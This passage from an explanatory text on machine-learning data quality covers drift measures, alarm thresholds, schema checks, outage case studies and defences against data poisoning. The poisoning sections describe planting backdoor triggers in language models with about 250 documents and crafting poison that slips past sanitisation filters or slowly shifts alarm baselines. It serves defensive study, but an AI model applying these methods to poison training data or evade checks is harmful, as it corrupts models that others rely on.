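where *p*ᵢ is a category's share in training and *q*ᵢ its share in use. For the three types of sale, this gives

(−0.15) ln 0.75 + 0.10 ln 1.333 + 0.05 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.043 + 0.029 + 0.020 = 0.092.

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means a small change and one above 0.25 means a large one. Under that rule the bank would take no action, even though the largest difference has already exceeded its limit. Neither figure shows whether the model still works, because that depends on how much the model relies on the type of sale.

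The two measures also differ in how they treat rare categories. If a category grows from 50 to 52 per cent, it adds less than 0.001 to the index. A category that grows from 0.1 to 2 per cent changes by about the same amount but adds 0.057, more than 70 times as much. The index is therefore better at revealing that a small country has suddenly become a frequent source of purchases. It is also more sensitive to noise in small categories, and it becomes infinite if a share falls to zero. Programs usually avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number the programmer chose.

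Small samples can produce a high index by chance. If nothing has changed and the training set is much larger than the new sample, the index for *B* categories and *m* new purchases is typically around (*B* − 1)/*m*. For 10 categories and 100 purchases this is 0.09, almost the same as in the example above. For a million purchases it is 0.000009. The index of 0.092 is therefore strong evidence of a change if it comes from a busy hour, but very weak evidence if it comes from a quiet night in one small country. A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with millions of purchases it will detect changes too small to affect any decision.

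The bank should compare today's purchases with both the training data and yesterday's purchases. If the share of online purchases rises by half a percentage point a week, the daily comparison will never set off an alarm, but after 30 weeks the share will be 15 points above its level in training. The daily comparison is better at catching a sudden fault, such as one caused by a new version of the supplier's software, because slow changes have no time to build up in one day.

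### Thresholds and the cost of false alarms

A strict threshold catches more faults but also sets off more alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose the bank checks 500 features every hour, and that each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. It will get

500 × 24 × 0.01 = 120

false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, they use up 20 working hours. If a real fault occurs once a month, only about 1 alarm in 3,600 is genuine, and an employee who has learned to dismiss the others will probably dismiss that one too. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, list such "alert fatigue" among the main weaknesses of current tools, along with rules so general that they miss real errors.

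Deequ allows two levels of response. In the video example, it issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error if more than four. If the bank's 12,000 daily measurements followed a normal distribution, three standard deviations would give about 32 false alarms a day and four would give less than one. Real measurements tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the bank should expect more false alarms.

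Many of those extremes have a regular cause. The number of purchases on a Saturday afternoon may be far from the weekly average but close to the average for Saturday afternoons. Schelter and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may not work for data with seasons or trends, and let users supply their own forecasting methods. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* also mentions algorithms that derive thresholds from past measurements.

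Requiring two failures in a row would reduce the 120 false alarms to about one a day if successive hours were independent, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 12,000 = 1.2. The hours usually aren't independent, because whatever made one unusual often continues into the next. The bank would also learn of a real fault an hour later. This delay may be acceptable for a slow change in online purchases, but not for a fault that makes the model decline every customer's grocery purchases.

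To choose a threshold, the bank can replay three months of past data that caused no trouble and count the false alarms. It can then plant errors in copies of the same data by multiplying amounts by 100, deleting countries and swapping two fields, and count how many the checks miss. The second count covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The bank should also group alarms by source, so that a faulty delivery affecting 50 features produces one message rather than 50.

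An unexpected distribution can indicate a problem even if every field is correct. Schelter and colleagues used Deequ to track the daily share of controversial comments on several Reddit discussion boards. On some boards, the share rose suddenly on days when many users had been deleted. The researchers took this as a sign of trolling, which could harm a model trained on the comments.

### Rules that depend on the program using the data

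A rule drafted from data alone may have little to do with what the model or the software around it needs. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel company that feeds the same bookings to three programs and checks the bookings against rules drafted by Deequ.

On the first night, the bookings pass the checks, but the program that emails discounts crashes because a completed booking has no email address. On the second night, the checks reject a batch because it contains an unfamiliar location code and a rare type of guest, both of which the programs can handle. When the engineers release that batch, the program that trains a model fails because it divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero. This produces "not a number" values, which can destroy a training run. Checking that revenue was a number would not have prevented the failure, because every revenue figure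 was a number.

For Chen and colleagues, an ideal test for a program accepts a batch of data exactly when the program would handle it correctly. Their system, PrismaDV, uses a language model to read the program's code, find the columns it uses, infer its hidden assumptions and write checks for them. On 60 programs and five data sets, it beat the other methods by more than 26 points in F1 score. This score combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are justified, and recall *R*, the share of real problems found:

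F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 in points, and is high only if both parts are high. The researchers built the benchmarks themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a company with old, badly written code.

PrismaDV also measures how often a failed check coincides with a failure of the program, and uses the informative cases to improve its instructions to the language model. A bank could make the same comparison by hand. If a check has failed 40 times in a year and the model worked normally each time, the check's limit is probably too strict.

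Feeding a program artificial data until something breaks can also reveal hidden assumptions. Chen and colleagues point out that many companies cannot do this safely, because running the program again may send customers another email or trigger actions in other systems.

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) also uses a language model to write rules, but bases them on the meaning of the data. The model writes the rules as ordinary code, so it doesn't have to be queried about every cell in a table. On ten data sets with known errors, this method's F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. An older method did better only on hospital records, with 0.99 against 0.86. A simple rule that flags values outside the usual range scored zero on nine of the ten data sets. Such a rule can detect amounts entered in cents in a column of euros, but it apparently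 misses most of the errors in these tables.

### Checks on text and retrieval collections

Deequ and PrismaDV check tables, but a chatbot learns from text and looks up answers in documents. Text has no columns to check, so the developer has to calculate properties such as a document's length, its language or the number of different tokens it contains, and check those. Kojic and colleagues used a range check of this kind when they set a minimum of 82 different tokens for their coding model.

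Conversion faults often produce text that is still in a valid format. If a program reads French text with the wrong character encoding, "café" becomes "cafÃ©". One such word is weak evidence of a fault, but a sudden rise in the share of documents containing "Ã©" suggests that a program is making this error. The developer can also compare the shares of languages or websites in a new crawl with those in the last one. If German falls from 6 per cent of the text to 0.5 per cent, a filter has probably removed it by mistake.

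Rules that check each document on its own can easily remove good text, such as song lyrics, which repeat lines, or tables, which contain few ordinary words. A developer should therefore read a random sample of the rejected documents before deleting them, especially if most come from one source.

The bank's help pages need a schema that gives each page an owner, a date, a topic and a status such as "current" or "withdrawn". A check that each topic has only one current page would have caught the two pages with different refund periods. The bank should also check that the number of pages in the search index matches the number it approved, and that each page contains text, because a scanned document may produce an empty file.

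Embeddings, the lists of numbers the system uses to find relevant pages, can look valid and still be wrong, as amounts in cents can. Suppose the bank adopts a new embedding model but uses it only for new pages. The old and new embeddings may have the same length and equally plausible values, but comparing them is meaningless. Recording the model version with each embedding would reveal the mismatch.

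The bank can also keep a list of 50 typical questions, each with the page that answers it. After every update, it counts how many of the questions lead the system to retrieve the right page. If the number falls from 48 to 20, something is wrong, such as faulty embeddings, empty files or an accidental deletion. This test takes more work to set up than a range check, and it covers only the topics in the questions.

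### Where to put the checks

#### Before training

Before training, the bank has the whole data set and enough time to examine it. In Amazon's tests, Deequ calculated basic statistics for a table of 120 million products in less than a minute on five machines, which suggests that such checks need only modest computing resources. A failed check at this point delays training, but a fault discovered later may waste the entire training run.

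The team that produces the data can run the checks even earlier. According to Schelter and colleagues, some of Amazon's data producers used Deequ to stop publication when they found anomalies. Producers and users could also share rules, so a team that depended on a field could have its requirement checked at the source. If the payment supplier had run the bank's median check before releasing its data, it might never have sent amounts in cents.

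#### Before a generated file goes out

A uniqueness check would have stopped the duplicated rows in Cloudflare's bot-detection file in November 2025. Deequ defines uniqueness as the number of values that occur exactly once, divided by the number of different values. If, for example, each of 60 feature names appeared four times (Cloudflare has not published the exact numbers), the file would have 240 rows and a uniqueness of 0/60 = 0 instead of 1. A row-count check would also have stopped the file, since 240 is above the limit of 200.

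The uniqueness check is more precise than the row count. If the fault had only doubled the rows from 60 to 120, the file would have stayed under the limit, but its uniqueness would still have been zero. The check has to compare only the names, because a search for identical rows would miss two features with the same name but different types.

Cloudflare's software checked the number of features only after the file had reached the machines that handled customers' traffic. The machine that built the file could have run the same check before sending it. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users.

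Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that by spring 2026 the company was releasing most new configuration files in stages, with software that monitors for problems and can reverse the change. Cloudflare expects that the faulty bot-detection file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. A staged release is a kind of check that can find faults no schema covers, but only after some customers have experienced them. It also slows updates meant to react quickly to new bots.

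Cloudflare's engineering rules now require every service to check that the systems it depends on are "in an expected state" before it processes anything. An AI system reviews code for violations. The company says its outage of 5 December 2025 had the same underlying cause, code that assumed its input would always be valid.

A check should take its limits from the program that will read the file. If CrowdStrike's checking program and the software on customers' computers had read the input count from the same versioned schema, the mismatch between 21 and 20 inputs would have been much harder to overlook.

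#### At each request

When a customer pays, the bank has only milliseconds to check a single purchase. It can check types, ranges, permitted values and the length of the shop description, but one purchase can't show whether the distribution has changed. The bank can add each purchase to running totals, and a separate program can compare these with the training data every minute, so the slower checks don't delay the payment.

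Checks on live data should use the same schema as the checks before training. If the training team allows amounts up to 5,000 and the team running the live system allows up to 50,000, the model will receive purchases larger than any it was trained on, even though both teams' checks pass. The bank should also check the features just before they enter the model, because a mistake in the pipeline can turn a correct message into a wrong value.

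In a separate control, ENISA recommends a dashboard of key indicators so that staff can quickly identify anomalies in a model already in operation. For the fraud model, an obvious indicator would be the share of declined purchases, which would have risen sharply after the switch to cents even without a rule about amounts. But this indicator measures the damage, so it rises only after customers' cards have stopped working.

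### Plausible values and patient attackers

A value can pass every check and still be wrong. Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic from semantic accuracy. If a catalogue lists a red product's colour as "blue", the entry is syntactically accurate, because blue is a colour, but semantically wrong. The size "XL" in the same field would be wrong in both senses. Most schema rules test only whether a value could be right. A €35 purchase recorded as €53 is within all the bank's limits, and such mistakes do not change the median if they are rare.

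Deequ can look for wrong values that contradict other fields by training a small model to predict one column from the rest. In a test on 845,000 fashion products, the model predicted a product's brand from its name alone with an F1 score above 97 per cent. A drop in that score after a new delivery of data would be a reason to check for products with the wrong brand. The method works only when the data contains the same information twice, so it can't detect whether a customer who disputes a petrol purchase is lying, because no other field in the bank's records shows that.

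Attackers can also choose data that stay within the limits. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger in a large language model were a tiny fraction of its training data, so they would not noticeably change the average document length or the share of any language. The sponge examples that Shumailov and colleagues tested in 2020 had at most 50 characters, a tenth of what the bank's schema allows for a shop description.

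A patient attacker can change what counts as normal. Suppose the bank accepts a chain's fraud rate as long as it is no more than 10 per cent higher than the day before. The criminals at the petrol stations could increase their false disputes so that the rate grows by 9 per cent a day. It would rise from 0.2 to 50 per cent in about two months without setting off the alarm. If the bank instead compared the rate with a fixed figure from before the attack, it would see the rate triple within two weeks. But a tripling of real fraud at the chain would set off the same alarm, and the bank could not tell from the rate alone which had happened.

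## Filtering poisoned samples and the limits of filtering

An attacker who knows a schema's limits can keep every poisoned record within them, so the defender has to look for other signs of poison. The defender can test whether a sample makes the model worse, or discard samples that look unlike the rest. A defender can also leave the poison in and train many separate models, so that each poisoned sample affects only one of them. All three methods have worked in experiments, but the results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the defence and how many samples they can add.

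### Testing what each sample does

Nelson and colleagues, who made a spam filter useless by sending it messages full of ordinary words, also proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact. For each new message, the defender takes four steps:

1. Train a filter on a small set of messages.
2. Add the new message to that set and train a second filter.
3. Run both filters on separate messages whose labels the defender trusts.
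4. Reject the new message if the second filter makes substantially more mistakes.

Their test used a training set of 20 messages and a trusted set of 50. Sets this small make the effect of one message visible. One message is almost 5 per cent of a training set of 21, but in a set of 10,000 it would probably not change any decision.

The defence greatly reduced the damage from this attack, but the attack messages were easy to detect. Some versions contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. At 2 per cent of the mail, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. A limit on length would also have caught them, although Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could adjust the messages to get around it.

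Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the poisoned messages and adjusting the filter's cut-offs. By default, the filter they attacked labels a message as spam if its score is above 0.9. If an attack pushes ordinary messages up to 0.95 while real spam scores 0.99, a cut-off of 0.97 still separates them. They make weaker claims for this method, which fails once the scores of ordinary messages and spam overlap.

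Testing every sample takes a lot of computation. Five tests for each of 10,000 messages require at least 50,000 rounds of training. This is feasible for a spam filter that only counts words, but it would take almost six years for a model that needs an hour to train. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises the method for this inefficiency and for not specifying how to choose the small training sets, although that choice affects which samples the method catches.

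A more serious weakness is that some samples do harm only in combination. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns that such samples may escape the test, even in a version that measures their effect on one particular target. The false disputes at the petrol stations are an example. The chain had 1,000 purchases, 2 of them fraudulent, so after *k* false disputes the share labelled as fraud is

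(2 + *k*) / (1000 + *k*).

If the model's score equals this share, it exceeds the bank's cut-off of 0.5 only when *k* is at least 997. If the bank tested the disputes one at a time, it would find that none of them changes a decision. It could catch them by testing all recent disputes from one chain together, but it would need to know which records share a source.

The test also misses hidden triggers, unless the trusted examples happen to contain the secret phrase.

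### Removing outliers

Outlier filters need less computation because they don't retrain the model for every sample. They rely on the assumption that poison has to look different from clean data to have much effect. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) examined how much damage an attacker can do if this assumption is only partly true. They studied attacks that raise a classifier's overall error and likened these attacks to denial of service.

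Their filters treat each sample as a point *x* with a label *y*, for example an email's word counts and the label "spam". *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average points of the two classes. The sphere filter keeps a sample if it is close enough to the average of its own class:

|*x* − *μ*ᵧ| ≤ *r*.

The slab filter looks only at the direction that separates the classes, and keeps a sample if

|(*x* − *μ*ᵧ)·(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)| ≤ *s*.

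The defender chooses *r* and *s*. Small values catch more poison but also discard more clean data.

#### A bound on the damage

Suppose that there are *n* clean samples and that the attacker adds *εn* poisoned ones, all of which pass the filter. For any choice of parameters *θ*, define

*U*(*θ*) = (average loss of *θ* on the clean data) + *ε* × (highest loss of *θ* on any sample the filter would accept).

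The total loss of *θ* on the clean and poisoned data, divided by *n*, cannot exceed *U*(*θ*), because no poisoned sample can have a higher loss than the worst one the filter accepts. Training minimizes this total, so the resulting model cannot have a higher total than *θ*. Losses are never negative, so this model's average loss on the clean data alone is also at most *U*(*θ*). This holds for every *θ*, so the lowest value of *U* gives the tightest bound.

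Suppose some *θ* has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst sample the filter accepts. If the attacker adds 3 per cent poison, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. A looser filter that accepts a sample with a loss of 20 raises this bound to 0.65, which gives little assurance.

The bound is only approximate for new data. It assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean samples. It also requires a model whose training reliably finds the lowest loss. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because an attacker might steer their training towards a bad solution. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the bound for comparing filters at the design stage, since calculating it requires clean data.

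#### When the filter learns from the poison

The researchers first gave the filter the true class averages, which a real defender wouldn't know. On pictures of handwritten ones and sevens and on pictures of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent, even with 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. The guaranteed upper limits on the error were 7 and 10 per cent respectively. But on film reviews, only 3 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gave the attacker many ways to make poisoned samples that passed the filter.

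They then had the filter calculate the averages from the poisoned data. With up to 5 per cent poison, the two sets of pictures remained safe. At 30 per cent, the error rose from about 1 per cent to 40 per cent for the digits and 22 per cent for the dogs and fish. The poisoned samples had shifted the averages, which shifted the region that the filter accepted.

A defender can avoid this by fitting the filter to clean data that the attacker cannot alter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses such filters for models that learn from a stream of samples. For some attacker goals and strict filter thresholds, no number of poisoned samples is enough. In other cases, the attacker can bring the model as close as they like to their target, and halving the remaining distance takes only a fixed number of extra samples each time.

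### Poison made to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters. These were the sphere filter, the slab filter, one that removes samples far from their five nearest neighbours, one that removes samples a first model fits badly, and one that removes samples that don't follow the main patterns in the data.

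The attacker added 3 per cent poison, and each filter discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, so it could have removed all the poison. But the error of a spam classifier rose from 3 to 24 per cent whichever filter the defender used. About 30 per cent of the emails were spam, so letting every email through would have produced only slightly more errors. For the film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

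The attacker places many poisoned samples close together so that they no longer look isolated. In a group of six nearly identical samples, for example, each has five close neighbours. Grouping the samples does not weaken the attack against the simple classifiers in the study. Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, copies of two different samples, one from each class, can do as much damage as any more varied set. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can change each copy slightly.

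Grouping poisoned samples together does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, because a few poisoned samples barely move a class average. To get past these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful samples within the permitted distance. The sphere filter was still essential because without it the attacker could place samples at any distance and change the model at will. The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on the main patterns added almost nothing to the defence.

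None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded the filters. A company that tested its filter only against those attacks would have concluded it was safe.

The experiment favours the attacker in some ways. The simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the training method and the test data, while a real one would usually have to guess at least some of these. The poisoned emails were also only lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person might have noticed them. The attacks had little effect on the handwritten digits, where the two classes are far apart. How well a filter works therefore depends on the data, and a filter's success on pictures is weak evidence that it will work on text.

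### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do not try to identify the poison. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from each training example and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts. The calculation uses nothing but the example itself, so adding one example can't move any of the others.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
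3. Give every new input to all *k* models and return the most common answer.

One added sample can corrupt at most one model. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is safe against

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2⌋

added or removed samples, where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule for breaking ties can reduce this by one.

Suppose 93 fraud models vote on a purchase and the result is 62 to 31 for "legitimate". The formula gives 15.5, so no set of 15 poisoned samples can change the answer. Even if each sample flips one vote, the result is still 47 to 46. A sixteenth could make it 46 to 47. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The answer is therefore guaranteed to hold against only seven altered records.

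This guarantee holds for neural networks, whatever the poison looks like, and the bank can calculate it from the votes without a clean copy of the data. But it applies to one purchase at a time, and it means only that the poison didn't change the answer, which could still be wrong for other reasons.

#### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from less data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of samples that can be added or removed with half the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

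| Pictures | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy (per cent) | Samples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9 | 4 |

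Digits are simple enough that models trained on 20 images each were right about half the time, and 3,000 of them voting together did well. On the harder images, splitting the training data into more parts reduced both accuracy and protection, because the models disagreed so often that few votes had a large margin.

The results were much better when Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change labels but not pictures. Each model could then learn general features from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts, accuracy on the everyday objects and animals was 90.3 per cent, and the predictions for half the test pictures withstood 124 false labels. This version might suit the bank, which has a reliable record of each purchase but can't be sure that the customer's dispute is honest.

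*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can do much better than such a vote among models that learn from as little data as possible. On that view, the small numbers for the harder pictures mostly reflect how much data those tasks need. If a usable model needs 1,000 examples, a company with 50,000 can train about 50 models, and even a unanimous vote would withstand at most 25 poisoned samples.

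#### The cost in computing

Running *k* full-sized models takes *k* times as much computation per request as running one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced this by making the models smaller. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of their width, the number of values each layer produces. If the width of each model is divided by √*k*, the *k* models together should take about as much computation as one full-sized model.

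The test used 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, against 5.3 hours for the single large one. However, classifying 50,000 pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14, because some parts of a network don't shrink with the square of its width. A service that is more than five times slower is easier to overload, so the bank would have to buy more computers or accept a new risk to availability. The 16 models would protect it against at most 8 poisoned pictures among the 1.28 million.

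Wang and Feizi also describe a version that trains each model on data from a different period. If the bank trained one model for each of the last 24 months, two months of false disputes could corrupt only two votes, however many disputes the criminals filed. The bank could split its data by supplier in the same way. The protection depends on how many months or suppliers the attacker can reach, which may be easier to limit than the number of samples the attacker can poison.

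### Filters for language models

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious samples. During training, they can favour reliable samples or limit the influence of the rest. After training, they can look for signs of poisoning in the model or its inputs, or retrain the model to behave normally. Defences used after training need a small set of clean data and access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't apply them itself.

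Language models are too large for some of the methods that work for spam filters. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document to measure that document's effect. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data would take at least 500 models to guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, each of the 500 models would get 520 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

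Filtering individual documents is more practical. In that experiment, each poisoned document contained, after the trigger, 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict such text well, so a perplexity filter would probably have removed nearly all of the poisoned documents, though the experiment didn't test this.

The same filter would be much less useful against their other pretraining attack, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, because both halves of such a document can be ordinary text. A rule against changes of language would also remove dictionaries, language courses and many legitimate web pages. An attacker could also make a model useless by training it to refuse every request after the trigger, and the filter would have similar trouble there because polite refusals are fluent.

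Further training on clean data is another possible defence. However, the German backdoor faded at an unpredictable rate over 1,700 or more additional steps, so a developer could not know in advance how much training would be enough. Souly and colleagues concluded in 2025 that defences needed more research.

### 250 poisoned documents among 100 million

Suppose that a developer has collected 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and has a filter that catches 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean text. These rates are invented, and a real filter might do much worse. The filter removes

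250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and

99,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 clean ones.

Two or three poisoned documents remain after filtering, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The developer loses only a thousandth of the clean text, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff.

The average may understate the harm from this loss, because outlier filters tend to flag unusual text. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* warns that they can select harmless outliers. If 60,000 of the 100,000 flagged documents came from a language with only 200,000 documents in the collection, the model would lose 30 per cent of its text in that language.

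Only about 1 in 400 of the removed documents is poisoned, so the developer cannot treat a flag as evidence of an attack. Spending one minute checking each flagged document would take about 1,670 hours.

An attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter catches a share *r* of the poison, the number of documents the attacker has to plant for 250 to survive is

250 / (1 − *r*).

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant |
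|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 90 per cent | 2,500 |
| 99 per cent | 25,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 250,000 |

With the 99 per cent filter, the attacker has to plant 25,000 documents, 100 times as many as without it, for about 250 to survive. If the attacker plants fewer than 10,000, fewer than 100 should survive, and the attack will probably fail. Between 10,000 and 25,000, the outcome is uncertain, because Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250.

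This calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. But documents written from a single template resemble one another, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A catch rate of 99 per cent could mean that the filter removes every document in 99 attacks out of 100 and misses every document in the other, leaving all 250 in the data.

An attacker who can test drafts against the filter, or against a similar one, can look for the kind of document it misses. The attacks by Koh and colleagues showed that a filter that catches known poison can still miss poison designed to pass it. If the attacker finds a template that always passes, 250 documents are enough again. Keeping the filter secret may delay this, but relying on secrecy is risky because an attacker may be able to guess how a common type of filter works.

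Planting 25,000 documents would be hard for an outsider if the developer buys text from 20 known publishers. It is much easier on the open web, where a program can generate that many pages quickly and expired domains are cheap to buy. A filter therefore adds the most protection where the developer already limits who can supply data and how much they can supply.

A limit on each source would help. If the developer accepts at most 100 documents from any one website, the attacker needs 250 websites to plant 25,000. A propagandist who already runs thousands of fake websites could still plant that many with a few pages on each. To stop this, the developer would have to decide which websites may supply data, for example by accepting new ones only after a waiting period and an ownership check.

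## Whether controlling data makes a model reliable

A service can be unreliable even if its developer accepts data only from known sources, checks it against a schema and filters out most poisoned examples. The servers may fail, conditions may change so that the training data no longer match them, or a failed data check may bring the service down. How much the controls help also depends on what "reliable" means, because accuracy and availability are separate properties of a model.

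### Accuracy, availability and reliability

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Operators usually measure availability as the share of time the service answers promptly. This measure is narrower than the sense of availability used so far, because it counts even useless answers. Reliability is the probability that the service does its job for a stated period without failing.

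After the switch to cents, the bank's fraud model was fully available by the operators' measure because it answered in milliseconds, but it declined nearly everyone. Conversely, a model can have excellent test results and be unavailable because its server is down. Accuracy can also mislead. If 1 purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that approves every purchase is 99.9 per cent accurate but catches no fraud.

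A service can also be highly available without being reliable. One that stops for one second every hour is available 99.97 per cent of the time, the same as one that fails once a year for almost two and a half hours. Shoppers would hardly notice the one-second stops, but a computation that needs two uninterrupted hours would never finish.

If a service runs for an average time *U* between failures and takes an average time *D* to restore, its availability is

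*U* / (*U* + *D*).

Keeping bad data out lengthens *U*, and a good fallback shortens *D*. The argument that data controls make a model reliable rests on three premises:

1. Bad data cause a large share of failures.
2. The controls catch those data before they do much harm.
3. The service keeps running when a check fails.

The share of failures that data controls prevent is the product of three proportions. Suppose bad data cause 30 per cent of failures, the checks catch 80 per cent of those in time, and the service handles 90 per cent of the caught cases without interruption. The controls then prevent 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22 per cent, of all failures. Perfect checks and fallbacks would raise this only to 30 per cent.

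### How many failures start with data

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. They asked whether each outage was specific to machine learning, and whether it came from spreading the work over many computers that have to coordinate. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning.

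In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, gives the shares as 30 per cent "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent "inherent to distributed systems". McGlohon lists badly tested releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems as typical causes.

Data controls could prevent more or fewer failures than the 30 per cent classed as machine learning failures, because some failures caused by data fall outside that category and some within it have other causes. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 began with a change to database permissions and spread through a network of machines, so an analyst could easily class it as a distributed-systems failure, yet a check on one data file would have prevented it. A badly chosen learning rate is a machine learning failure that has nothing to do with bad data. The Google study is good evidence that these pipelines mostly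 fail in ordinary ways, but it doesn't measure how many failures began with data.

Two newer studies, both from Microsoft, come closer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 by cause:

| Cause | Share of severe incidents (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network faults | 27.2 |
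| Configuration | 24.5 |
| Bugs in code | 21.5 |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1 |
| Operating errors, such as expired credentials | 12.7 |

Some of the bugs, accounting for 6.7 per cent of all the severe incidents, were failures to check data that the model needed. In one case, a service accepted a malformed data set for fine-tuning and passed it on to other programs instead of rejecting it at upload. The true share of incidents caused by unchecked data is probably higher, because some configuration faults involve fixed limits much like Cloudflare's. But checking the model's data would not reveal other configuration faults, such as running too few copies of a model during maintenance.

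*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. The model's configuration was at fault in 25 of them. About four fifths of those 25 involved missing or incorrect headers, the descriptive fields that accompany a request. A schema might have caught these roughly 20 incidents, or 13 per cent of the total. The company introduced a standard schema for headers, and errors during deployments fell.

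A larger group of 94 incidents arose in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Timeouts and exhausted resources accounted for about 69 per cent of these, or roughly two fifths of all 156. Limits on each request would have helped more than checks on source and format, which would have done little against most of them. In one case, bursts of requests with unusually high settings for generating text overwhelmed the service, and engineers capped those settings and the number of tokens waiting in the queue.

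Both studies assigned only one cause to each incident and counted incidents rather than harm. Unity's bad customer data would have counted as one incident, although the company expected the effects to last three quarters. A model that slowly gets worse may never appear in an incident database. Bad data therefore seem to cause a minority of outages but may well cause a larger share of the long, less visible failures that these studies miss.

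### How long bad data go unnoticed

The harm a fault does is roughly its rate multiplied by the time it lasts. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 purchases a day and a fault makes it wrongly decline 1 in 50. If a check finds the fault within a minute, the fault affects one or two customers. If finding it takes a day, it affects 2,000, and if the bank learns of it from complaints after three weeks, it affects 42,000.

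Operators often learn of incidents from people rather than from automatic monitors. People reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the monitors' reports for the AI services, against 3.8 per cent for the others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Ranganathan and colleagues report that monitors found about 74 per cent of the 2025 incidents. Detection may have improved, though the two studies selected their incidents differently.

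Faults that cause no crash are harder to notice. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five inference engines, where more than 35 per cent produced wrong output, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warns that model quality is so hard to monitor that "many incidents are detected first in public".

Shankar, who works on tools for monitoring models in use, gives the lack of immediate labels as one reason. The bank learns that it approved a purchase on a stolen card only when the cardholder disputes it, perhaps weeks later, and declined purchases produce no disputes. An operator who can't yet measure accuracy has to rely on indirect signs, such as the distribution of the inputs.

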